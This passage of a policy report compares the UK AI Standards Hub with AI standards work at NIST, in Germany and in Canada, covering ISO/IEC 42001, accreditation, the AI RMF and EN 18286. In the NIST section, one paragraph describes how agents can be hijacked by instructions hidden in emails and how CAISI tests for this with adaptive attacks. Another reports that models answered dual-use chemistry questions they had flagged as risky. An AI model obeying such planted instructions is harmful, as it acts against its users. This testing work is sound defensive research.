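# The UK AI Standards Hub compared with AI standards programmes in the United States, Germany and Canada

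## What does the UK AI Standards Hub do, and what is known about its effect?

The UK AI Standards Hub ("the Hub") is a partnership that helps people find, use and contribute to technical standards for artificial intelligence. Three British institutions launched it in October 2022: the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; the British Standards Institution (BSI); and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The Hub does not write standards itself. The programmes in the United States, Germany and Canada work differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own guidance on AI risk. In Germany, the standards bodies DIN and DKE have drawn up a roadmap of missing standards. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), which leads the Canadian standards system, has done related work.

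### From a draft to a certificate

A technical standard is a document that sets out terms, requirements, methods or good practice agreed by consensus in a committee. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), the UK government's strategy for digital standards up to 2030, describes digital standards as shared rules that let different devices and software work together and give businesses and consumers confidence.

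The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the central international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each voting country has one vote and takes part through a single national standards body, so companies of any size have to work through a national delegation.

A standard usually starts as a proposal from one national body. The member countries vote on whether to take it up, and several have to promise experts for the work. Those experts write a draft in a working group. The national bodies then send in comments, each with their preferred wording, and the group has to deal with every one. The draft then goes to the main ballot, where it passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly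 takes about three years.

Each country decides at home what its delegation will argue for. In the UK, a BSI committee called ART/1 makes this decision. An engineer who thinks a clause in a draft is unworkable can comment through BSI's website or join the committee, but either way she has to persuade ART/1 first. BSI's committees then take the UK position to ISO, where the UK delegation has to persuade the other countries' experts. None of these steps goes through the Hub, which can at most send the committees more and better-prepared people.

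The most relevant SC 42 standard here is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. An organisation that adopts it has to write an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls from an annex or justify leaving them out, and then audit itself and correct any problems. The standard sets no threshold for accuracy or bias, so a hospital that buys from a certified supplier knows that the supplier has a process for catching errors, but not how many errors the product makes.

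Conformity assessment is checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. Certification is one form of it, in which an outside firm audits the organisation and issues a certificate. In accreditation, a national body assesses the certification firm itself for competence, impartiality and consistency, in this case against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The UK's national body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to its annual report (UKAS, 2025), it is a private company that distributes no profits and is independent of government, though regulations of 2009 appoint it as the sole national accreditation body.

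UKAS developed its approach to ISO/IEC 42001 with national and international partners and ran a pilot before giving the first accreditation to BSI in November 2025. BSI both sells certification and runs the UK's standards committees, which is one reason to have an outside check on its auditors. LRQA, another certification firm, has since announced that it is accredited too. In August 2026 UKAS also accredited PECB to certify individuals as implementers and auditors of the standard (PECB, 2026).

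The number of organisations that hold an accredited certificate is harder to establish. In a press release published by ITWeb as *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*, BSI reported that 26% of the business leaders it surveyed were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells certification, and "taking steps to align" is too vague to show how many organisations are certified.

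The four countries in this comparison divide the work as follows.

| Country | National standards body (member of ISO) | Measurement institute | Accreditation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BSI | NPL | UKAS |
| United States | American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit | NIST, a federal agency | No single body; ANAB, which belongs to ANSI, accredits certification firms, and NIST accredits some laboratories |
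| Germany | DIN, with DKE for electrical standards in the IEC | Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB) | DAkkS |
| Canada | SCC | National Research Council | SCC |

ANSI, not NIST, is the US member of ISO. NIST's staff join SC 42 as experts in the American delegation, alongside people from companies and universities. In Canada, one public corporation, SCC, both represents the country in ISO and accredits the firms that certify against ISO's standards. The UK has separate organisations for measurement science, ISO membership and accreditation.

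### What a user finds at the Hub

The idea for the Hub comes from the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan published in 2021. In a January 2022 UK government press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Chris Philp named the Turing to lead a pilot, supported by BSI and NPL, and said the UK should "lead the world in developing AI standards". Britain had recently left the European Union, and the release linked the Hub to investment and jobs outside the EU.

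According to its partners, the AI Standards Hub aims to help people "navigate and actively participate in" international work on AI standards, with special attention to small companies and civil society groups, which seldom sit on standards committees. The Turing brought research on AI and its social effects, and coordinated the partners' dealings with government. BSI brought its knowledge of how committees work and its seats in ISO and IEC. NPL, which specialises in metrology, the science of measurement, brought expertise in how far a measured result can be trusted.

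The Hub's work has four "pillars". The first is an observatory, whose main part is a searchable database of standards, both published and in preparation. Users can filter it by issuing organisation or stage of development, ask to be notified when a standard's status changes, and follow links to BSI's site to read and comment on open drafts. Separate libraries cover laws, government strategies and research. Under the community pillar, users meet in workshops and online forums, and regulators have their own forum. The training pillar offers e-learning modules and live sessions on how committees write standards, how to contribute to them and how to apply them. Under the research pillar, the partners publish reports on strategic questions, such as which standards are missing.

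In the pilot activity that came closest to drafting standards, BSI used the Hub's events to gather comments from newcomers for ART/1. One workshop was about ISO/IEC work on transparent and explainable AI. ART/1 did not have to use the comments.

### The evaluation of the pilot

Most of the public evidence about the Hub's effect comes from *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), which assessed the pilot that ran from October 2022 to March 2023. Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, of the consultancy Oxford Information Labs, wrote it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had by then taken over the Hub from the ministry that created it. DSIT had provided about £1.3 million of seed money, and the partners added staff time and other help in kind.

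After six months, the database held 346 standards and users had run more than 6,000 searches in it. The website had drawn 15,100 visitors, and 869 people had opened accounts. The partners counted 801 live attendees at 13 events, presumably excluding the launch, which 1,024 people attended, most of them online. They also made seven e-learning modules and two research reports. The forum for regulators grew from 21 people to 71, who came from 25 regulatory bodies. That growth is perhaps the most encouraging of these results, because regulators had told the partners beforehand that they lacked the time and understanding to influence standards.

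But these are all counts of activity. The figures most closely related to influence on actual standards are smaller: ten notices about changes in a standard's status, four drafts on which the Hub recommended that users comment, and 793 clicks through to the BSI site that housed the drafts. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many clicks led to a comment, how many comments ART/1 adopted, or whether SC 42 changed any wording as a result. The partners wanted a measure of influence, such as a percentage rise in UK participation in standards development, and the evaluation recommended firmer indicators with targets.

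The evaluators relied on 16 interviews and a survey with 29 replies, equal to 3.34% of user accounts, for users' opinions. DSIT, which had funded the Hub and commissioned the evaluation, conducted both the interviews and the survey. Oxford Information Labs analysed the evidence independently but gathered answers itself only from DSIT and the three partners.

Of the 29 people who replied to the survey, 25 responded to the statement that the Hub helps the UK's AI community to influence and engage in standards development, and 17 of them (68%) agreed. If they had been a random sample, the true share among all users could still lie anywhere between roughly 46% and 85%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But they chose to reply, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that people who had signed up and lost interest were less likely to do so. The margin of error does not account for this bias. The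 only certain finding is that 17 of the 869 account holders, about 2%, held this view.

The scoring also makes the result look better than it is. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted anyone who gave a 6 or higher as a "promoter", only a 5 as neutral, and 1 to 4 as negative. Market researchers normally reserve "promoter" for people who give a 9 or a 10. The highest figure in the evaluation comes from a different question, on which 82.4% agreed that the Hub is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. With at most 29 replies, that percentage can only mean 14 people out of 17.

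A small group of volunteers can still be good evidence that a problem or need exists, though not of how common it is. One interviewee from civil society complained that standards organisations give newcomers "very boring documents" and no introduction, and others found the system "impenetrable". These barriers are real whatever the other 840 account holders think, and training is a sensible response to them. The same is true of the needs behind users' requests, above all for practical guidance on applying standards in particular sectors. The partners reported little involvement from civil society and more interest around London than elsewhere. Most interviewees recognised that they could not tell whether the Hub had led anyone to adopt a standard.

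The evaluation's best-known finding, and its least reliable, is that the Hub was helping the UK to have an internationally recognised voice in AI standards. Taylor and colleagues report in the summary that 67% of respondents agreed with this statement. In the body of the evaluation the same statement appears twice with different results, just under 67% of 24 respondents and then 56% of 25. The questionnaire contained three nearly identical statements about an international voice, covering the development of standards, market behaviour and policy decisions. Someone most likely pasted the first over one of the others, and the text doesn't show which percentage belongs to which statement. The difference is only two people, 16 against 14. Neither figure measures international recognition, because DSIT asked the Hub's own users rather than delegates from other countries. The evaluators noted that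 the Hub's international work was less obvious to those users than to the partners. The government nevertheless announced that the Hub had "helped the UK have an internationally recognized voice", according to MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*.

DSIT later commissioned a second independent evaluation. Its survey, which was open in late 2025, covered how the Hub supports engagement, awareness, training and collaboration. No findings appear to be public. A larger survey would help with the sampling problem, but ART/1's records of who joined and who commented, before and after 2022, would do much more to show an effect on standards.

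### Money and leadership since the pilot

The partners and DSIT already disagreed about funding during the pilot. The partners told the evaluators that a six-month horizon and uncertainty about what would follow had kept them from setting long-term goals, and they wanted DSIT to keep contributing. DSIT wanted them to take full ownership of the Hub and find several sources of funding, which it thought would add legitimacy and ease pressure on public budgets in hard times.

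DSIT's position creates a problem because the small firms and civil society groups that the Hub most wants to reach are the least able to pay for it. Large companies could pay, but corporate sponsorship would put at risk the Hub's reputation for commercial neutrality, which the partners credited to DSIT's backing. Taylor and colleagues raised part of this problem when they warned that charging users might force a change of strategy. They advised the partners to spend the next six months planning for the following two or three years, and advised DSIT either to prepare an orderly exit or to become a formal partner and share the costs.

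It is unclear which course was chosen. On its About page, the Hub still credits DSIT with supporting it, but gives no budget or director's name. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, sending AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and much of science and innovation to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The announcement did not mention the Hub. BIST seems more likely to take responsibility for it, because it succeeds the department that licensed UKAS to use the national accreditation symbols, but this is a guess.

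The Turing has also had upheavals. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. Florian Ostmann, who led the institute's work on the Hub, has left for the London School of Economics (LSE, *Dr Florian Ostmann*). Ana Alania, described in OECD's *Ana Alania* as "driving the work" of the Hub at the Turing, now manages AI programmes at NPL. The Turing remains a partner and still assigns staff to the Hub. But the speakers listed for the Hub's March 2026 summit included seven people from NPL, five from BSI and three from the Turing (AI Standards Hub, 2026), which suggests that NPL and BSI may now be more active in the Hub than the Turing is.

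The frequency of the Hub's newsletter is a rough gauge of whether the Turing's troubles slowed its work. During the pilot, the newsletter came out about every two weeks and had reached 17 issues by April 2023. The AI Standards Hub's *Newsletters* page lists six issues between February 2025 and June 2026. The first two, in February and June 2025, were nearly four months apart, and both came out before Kyle's intervention. The slower pace therefore began before he intervened, and the end of the pilot funding could explain it just as well as the Turing's troubles.

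### UKAS and the new measurement centre

The Turing's part has become less prominent, and the Hub has moved closer to the work of checking AI systems. The 2023 evaluation reported three partners, but by March 2026 the Hub's programme named a fourth, UKAS. The About page lists UKAS among the organisations behind the Hub, although its opening sentence still describes a partnership of three, and the page gives no date or reason for the addition.

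The most likely reason is that UKAS had made AI one of its main lines of work. Besides the ISO/IEC 42001 pilot, it had founded the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, an international group of accreditation, certification and standards bodies that promotes ISO/IEC 42001 and wants countries to recognise one another's AI certificates. The consortium's chair, Adam Leon Smith, is also deputy chair of the UK's national AI standards committee. UKAS also accredits another of the Hub's four partners to sell certificates for a standard that the Hub helps people find. Nothing suggests that anyone has abused these overlapping roles, but they bear on any claim that the Hub is a neutral guide.

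In DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government considered how to support a market of independent firms that test and audit AI. A fund followed, and on 29 January 2026 NPL announced a Centre for AI Measurement as a main part of it. According to the contract notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the government awarded NPL the contract without a competition, and it is worth £10.5 million before tax from April 2026 to March 2030. The Centre's head, Stacie Hoffmann, previously oversaw the Hub at DSIT.

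The centre is meant to supply methods for finding out how well a particular system works, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide. This is harder than running a benchmark because, as Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, a test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but a buyer also needs to know the conditions of the test, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies to their own data and staff. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, lists tasks that include defining exactly what a test measures and quantifying its uncertainty. If that succeeds, standards committees will have tested methods to include in their standards, and certification firms will have stronger evidence to examine than a company's paperwork. The work is at an early stage, and NPL's call for evidence on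 which testing problems to tackle first closed only on 9 October.

The centre's contract also covers sharing knowledge across the AI assurance sector and with international partners. In *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, Horton (2026) reported that the centre would bring together government, regulators and industry. The Hub's community pillar already does much of this, and the centre has four years of funding for it.

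## How does the United States shape AI standards through NIST?

Unlike the Hub, which leaves the writing to others, NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes AI guidance under its own name. It also coordinates the federal agencies whose staff sit on standards committees, which are mostly private in the United States. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), the slides from a NIST webinar in March 2026, distinguishes between these two roles because an agency's voluntary guidelines do not need the consensus that a standard does. NIST can therefore rewrite its guidance whenever it or the White House wishes, but it does not cast the American vote in SC 42.

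### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its main guidance on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023. Congress had directed the work in a 2020 law, so the framework does not depend on any president's executive order. NIST says it held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It calls the process consensus-driven, but it held no ballot like ISO's and decided the final wording itself.

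The first part of the AI RMF describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. These traits can conflict. For example, a bank that deletes its customers' ethnicity from its records protects their privacy but makes it harder to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently.

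The second part sets out four functions. Suppose the bank wants software to screen loan applications. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it works out what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those problems, and under Manage, it decides whether to fix the software, restrict its use or withdraw it. The bank applies Govern across the whole organisation and can repeat the other three functions for each system. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long, and a separate Playbook suggests ways to carry them out.

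Profiles adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply.

### Fairness without a pass mark

Measure 2.11 is the subcategory on fairness and bias. An organisation that follows it evaluates the fairness and bias problems it identified under Map and documents the results. The Playbook suggests identifying the groups that the system might harm, choosing measures of fairness, comparing the groups and consulting the people affected.

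Suppose the bank tests its software on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 700 people would repay a loan, and in the second 500 would. The software approves 90% of those who would repay and nobody else, so it approves 63% of the first group and 45% of the second. It looks unfair on one common measure, demographic parity, which compares approval rates. It looks perfectly fair on another, equal opportunity, because a person who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in either group.

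The bank can follow Measure 2.11 using any fairness measure, provided it can explain its choice and records the result. The subcategory sets no limit that an 18-percentage-point gap would exceed. In 1978, by contrast, US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the best-performing group's rate as a sign of discrimination. The bank's rates of 45% and 63% give a ratio of 71%, so a hiring tool with the same figures would fall below that threshold.

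A single threshold for every use of AI would make little sense, since a gap that is tolerable in film recommendations may be unacceptable in cancer screening. The lack of a threshold also reflects immature science. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) describes risk management frameworks as especially important while there are no agreed measurements on which to base performance standards. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a buyer still has to ask the supplier for test results.

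### Evidence of use

Nobody seems to know how many organisations use the AI RMF. The framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, points to examples of use but gives no total. NIST issues no certificate, so a company can claim to follow the framework without anyone having checked. A NIST study put the economic impact of the agency's Advanced Encryption Standard at $250 billion over 20 years, but there appears to be no comparable figure for the AI RMF.

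State laws provide firmer evidence of the framework's influence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. A company that breaks it has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that takes account of the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework.

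These laws give companies a reason to use NIST's guidance, though they don't show how many do. Montana only requires operators to consider it, and both states accept other frameworks. Because the reference is to the "latest" version, when NIST revises the document it also changes what companies in that state can rely on, without a vote by state legislators.

### The instruction to revise the framework

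In July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. The White House argued that federal policy should not interfere with free expression in AI, and that the AI systems the government buys should reflect objective truth and no social agenda.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that the government should not impose its own version of reality on AI models. Both positions have some merit. People disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a company that wants a legal defence in Texas may not feel free to ignore "voluntary" advice about it. But deleting a word from the guidance does not remove the risk. A chatbot that invents medical advice still harms its users, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still forbid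 a bank to discriminate by race or sex.

How much would change depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. Govern 3 explicitly covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so it is an obvious candidate for removal or rewriting. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact, which is broader than climate change. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias but mentions none of the listed subjects, so NIST would not change it if it read the instruction literally.

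The revision is taking a long time, although it sounds like a matter of deleting words. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in slides for its advisory committee that March, and its website still describes version 1.0 as under revision. Research on the same subjects has continued. One group in NIST's AI consortium, which has "Bias Effects" in its name, is looking for ways to reduce misinformation from language models that intelligence analysts use.

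### Federal agencies on private committees

NIST's coordinating job goes back to an executive order of February 2019, in President Trump's first term. NIST responded that August with a plan for federal engagement, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). As ANSI (2019) summarised it, the plan made four recommendations:

- improve knowledge of AI standards, leadership and coordination among federal agencies;
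- support research on how to build trustworthiness into standards;
- expand partnerships between government and the private sector to develop and use standards;
- engage internationally in ways that serve US economic and security needs.

The plan left private organisations in charge of writing the standards. Hundreds of standards development organisations (SDOs) are based in the United States, and ANSI accredits many of them and brings their views together. Federal employees take part in SDOs alongside people from companies, universities and consumer groups. A Food and Drug Administration official who wants a clause in a medical AI standard therefore has to convince the rest of the committee, much as the British engineer has to convince ART/1.

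NIST chairs an interagency committee on standards policy, and a working group under it tries to keep agencies from working against each other. NIST also collects information on each agency's priorities and recommends where agencies should take part in standards work. In March 2022 it reported to Congress on progress under the plan. This coordination should help agencies agree on a position, but it does not show whether standards committees accepted that position.

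### Which topics are ready for a standard

The 2024 plan for global engagement had a wider scope. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had called for it, and NIST prepared it with the State Department and other agencies. Most of its recommendations address American companies, universities and civil society as well as the government. They include training for newcomers and a "roadshow" at AI conferences, both of which resemble the Hub's training and community work.

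The most useful part of NIST's plan for global engagement on AI standards sorts topics by how ready they are for standardisation. NIST considered how widely people recognised the need for a standard, how urgent it was, whether international work would improve it and whether the science was good enough. NIST used judgement to apply these criteria and did not score the topics.

| Readiness | Topics | Main obstacle |
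|---|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; testing methods; origin of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data; incident response | Parts of some topics need more research: recording where an image came from may be ready, but watermarking is not |
| Needed, but requires more work first | Energy use of AI models; conformity assessment; datasets for testing | No standard way to measure energy use; the other two depend on earlier standards |
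| Needed, but requires basic research | Explaining AI outputs; how people and AI work together; hardware performance | Too little evidence on which methods work, and for what |

A standard written ahead of the science may be useless or even incoherent. But if the standard is delayed, companies and governments will choose their own methods in the meantime and may be reluctant to give them up. NIST compromised by starting with the mature parts of a topic and leaving the rest for later.

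ANSI reviewed the draft in May 2024 on behalf of its members. ANSI (2024) praised NIST's support for open, consensus-based work, offered to put it in touch with SDOs that write standards for particular sectors, and asked the government to keep prioritising standards that apply across sectors, such as SC 42's. ANSI had an interest in supporting the plan because its members include the organisations that write standards, and the plan confirmed their leading role.

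President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. NIST had promised in its plan to send the president a progress report within 180 days of publication, a deadline that fell within days of the revocation. It is unclear whether NIST delivered one. But NIST did not withdraw the plan. In April 2025 it issued a new edition, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), which it described as containing only "minor editorial updates". The new edition's summary does not mention Biden's order.

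The plan therefore remained as technical advice, but without the presidential order that had given it force. The 2024 edition also relied on the US Agency for International Development, among other agencies, to help train people from partner countries to take part in standards work, but the government closed that agency in July 2025.

### A centre for testing and for promoting American AI

Biden's government had also set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as SSTI reported, made it industry's main government contact for testing AI. Its duties include helping companies develop voluntary standards. According to the March 2026 slides, CAISI's aims include shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI", while NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs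 the zero drafts described below, aims to position the country "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

The aim of dominance fits badly with NIST's own advice. The 2024 plan argued that other countries will adopt a standard only if they see it as neutral between nations. American proposals in SC 42 need support from foreign delegates, who can also read NIST's slides. Advertising the goal of dominance gives rivals an easy argument against those proposals, although national ambition is normal in standards work and a technically good American proposal may still win.

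Most of CAISI's known work is testing. NIST has announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. In October 2026 Scale AI published the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), models often identified a question as risky and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it. This improves the test but makes the questions unsuitable for a published standard. A committee could instead standardise the method for writing such a test.

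The centre's position is insecure. It has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report on ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money.

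According to the same report, the centre has stopped publishing its research. This seems too sweeping, since NIST lists an item on a Chinese model that came out in mid-August 2026 and guidance on preparing for incidents. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). If Congress passed the bill, it would be harder for a president to abolish or redirect the centre.

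By late October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The change is awkward for standards work because shared terminology was among the most urgent topics in NIST's 2024 plan, and SC 42's standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, is built around "artificial intelligence".

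### Standards for AI agents

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as managing email or buying goods. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three lines of work: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use in its own standards. The National Science Foundation invests in the open-source work.

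The research shows why a standard for agents will be hard to write. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, for instance, and an agent that reads the email may obey it. To test for this, CAISI built a simulated office with thousands of realistic files and a program that keeps changing its attacks until one succeeds. It varied the attacks because fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts, and a standard with a fixed list of attacks would have the same weakness.

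By late March, CAISI had received about 400 responses to its questions on agent security and was preparing guidelines. The number of responses is a good sign of interest, but it is too early to find any effect on a finished standard.

### Zero drafts and the renamed consortium

NIST's most direct attempt to influence the text of standards is its "zero drafts" project. NIST first asks the public which topics matter and what a standard should contain. It then publishes an outline, then a full draft, and revises the text in response to comments. Finally, it offers the draft to an SDO as a proposal for a new standard. In SC 42, a national body such as ANSI would have to submit the proposal, and the committee could change any part of it.

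Both pilot topics come from the most urgent group in the 2024 plan, which suggests that the plan still guides NIST's work. One draft provides templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets, including lists of the information that developers should or could provide. The other sets out a general framework for testing AI systems but does not prescribe particular tests. Neither draft would add the passing threshold that Measure 2.11 lacks.

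Part of the work takes place in a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which NIST founded as the AI Safety Institute Consortium with more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, called for new members and broadened its purpose to include promoting American AI. NIST also encourages foreign organisations to apply under the notice it published in the Federal Register that day. One of the consortium's six task groups works on the testing draft and another on documentation templates. A British or German company could therefore help write a text that the American delegation later proposes to SC 42.

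Zero drafts should bring in people who would never join a committee. NIST has gone further in this than the Hub, whose workshops only gathered comments on other people's drafts. The promised gain in speed is less certain. NIST opened the project's web page in March 2025 and published its first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. The testing draft was still an outline at that point. If SC 42 took up the documentation draft early in 2027 and needed its usual three years, the standard would appear in 2030, about five years after NIST began. A well-prepared text might shorten the committee stage, but no zero draft has yet gone through that stage.

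## How do Germany and Canada identify missing AI standards, and what do they do next?

Germany and Canada began by surveying a whole field, whereas NIST uses its zero drafts to work on one or two standards at a time. Each country brought together several hundred people to list existing standards, identify missing ones and recommend who should write them, then published the results as a standardisation roadmap. A roadmap is not binding, so its value depends on whether committees take up the work.

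### The two German editions

The federal economics ministry commissioned both editions of the German roadmap as part of the government's AI strategy. DIN and DKE published the first in November 2020. More than 300 experts contributed to it and described 83 needs for action under seven topics, according to DIN's progress report, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024).

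DIN and DKE published the second edition of the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2022. More than 570 experts from industry, research, government and civil society worked on it in nine groups. The groups covered basic concepts and ethics, safety and security, testing and certification, how people and organisations work with AI, industrial automation, mobility, medicine, financial services, and energy and environment. The group leaders and a high-level coordination group then agreed on six main recommendations in a closed meeting.

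According to DIN's summary, *Recommendations for Action for AI Standardization*, companies supplied 49% of the contributors, and trade unions and cooperatives together supplied 2%. That balance probably affected the list of gaps, because a gap is listed only if a contributor sees it as a problem.

The roadmap lists 116 needs. DIN's progress report on the second edition, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024), gives 122 because DIN added the six main recommendations to the total. Of the 122, 88 call for standards, 14 for research and nine for legislation.

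| Main recommendation of the second edition | What DIN listed as follow-up in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| A certification programme for trustworthy AI in all sectors | The draft of ISO/IEC 42006; a project called AICRIS |
| Data infrastructure and standards for data quality | The ISO/IEC 5259 series; a technical report at an early stage |
| Treat people as part of the system throughout the life of an AI system | Discussion in DIN's ergonomics committee |
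| Rules for assessing medical AI that keeps learning | Several drafts, including one on dentistry; ISO/IEC 42006; AICRIS |
| Safe and trustworthy AI in mobility | Many documents, including ISO/PAS 8800; ISO/IEC 42006; AICRIS |
| Common data standards and modelling methods for efficient, sustainable AI | Many documents, including ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terms |

DIN is generous in matching standards to the roadmap's recommendations. It counts ISO/IEC 42006 towards three of the six. For medicine, the roadmap called for conditions under which a system that keeps learning could release its own updates automatically, but one of the standards DIN lists as a match is a dental standard on annotating data. The recommendation about people had led only to a discussion.

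### One German gap, followed to a standard

The roadmap's first recommendation was a certification programme that would let industry, public authorities and civil society check AI objectively. The programme would use reliable, reproducible tests and include a general quality standard, to which each industry could add its own requirements.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, fills part of this gap. It sets extra requirements for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. Previously, accreditation bodies had only the general rules for management system audits. ISO/IEC 42006 covers how auditors examine a company's management of AI but contains no test of an AI system, so the reproducible tests are still missing. DIN's list does not show that the roadmap led to the standard, because many countries wrote it together and DIN does not record who proposed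 it.

The figures on people are better evidence. By December 2024, DIN had brought 346 AI specialists into standards work while carrying out the roadmap, 85 of them in standards committees and 261 in less formal groups. The Hub's evaluation has no comparable number. DIN did the counting itself, and some of the 85 might have joined anyway, but a new committee member can influence a standard's text much more directly than a website visitor can.

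There appears to be no third edition, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* page still presents the second. The German list therefore dates from the month after ChatGPT's release. DIN has since started a project on language models and a user group on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

### From a German committee to European law

A German company that wants Europe to close one of these gaps can take its proposal to the joint DIN and DKE committee on AI. If the committee agrees, German delegates argue for the proposal in JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards, such as those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or the European market needs something different.

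EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI, came about in the second way. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), to the national standards bodies for comment. DIN (2026) invited comments from the German public until 20 April. StandICT.eu's page about the standard, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a German expert, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor. A convenor runs the meetings and is supposed to stay neutral, so his role suggests German involvement but not German control.

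CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. National bodies must then adopt it as a national standard. DIN (2026) sells the German version from €149.80.

The European Commission had asked for such standards because the EU's AI Act states its requirements in general terms. The Act classes software for screening loan applications as high-risk, for example, so Article 17 requires a firm that sells it to have a quality management system. The firm can design its own system and convince the authorities that it is good enough. Or it can follow EN 18286, and the authorities will presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

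This presumption starts only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it first checks whether the standard reflects the law. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the standard had no legal effect until the citation appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The firm still gets no presumption that its software is accurate, because Article 17 covers how a company works and other articles cover the product.

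### Late standards and a later deadline

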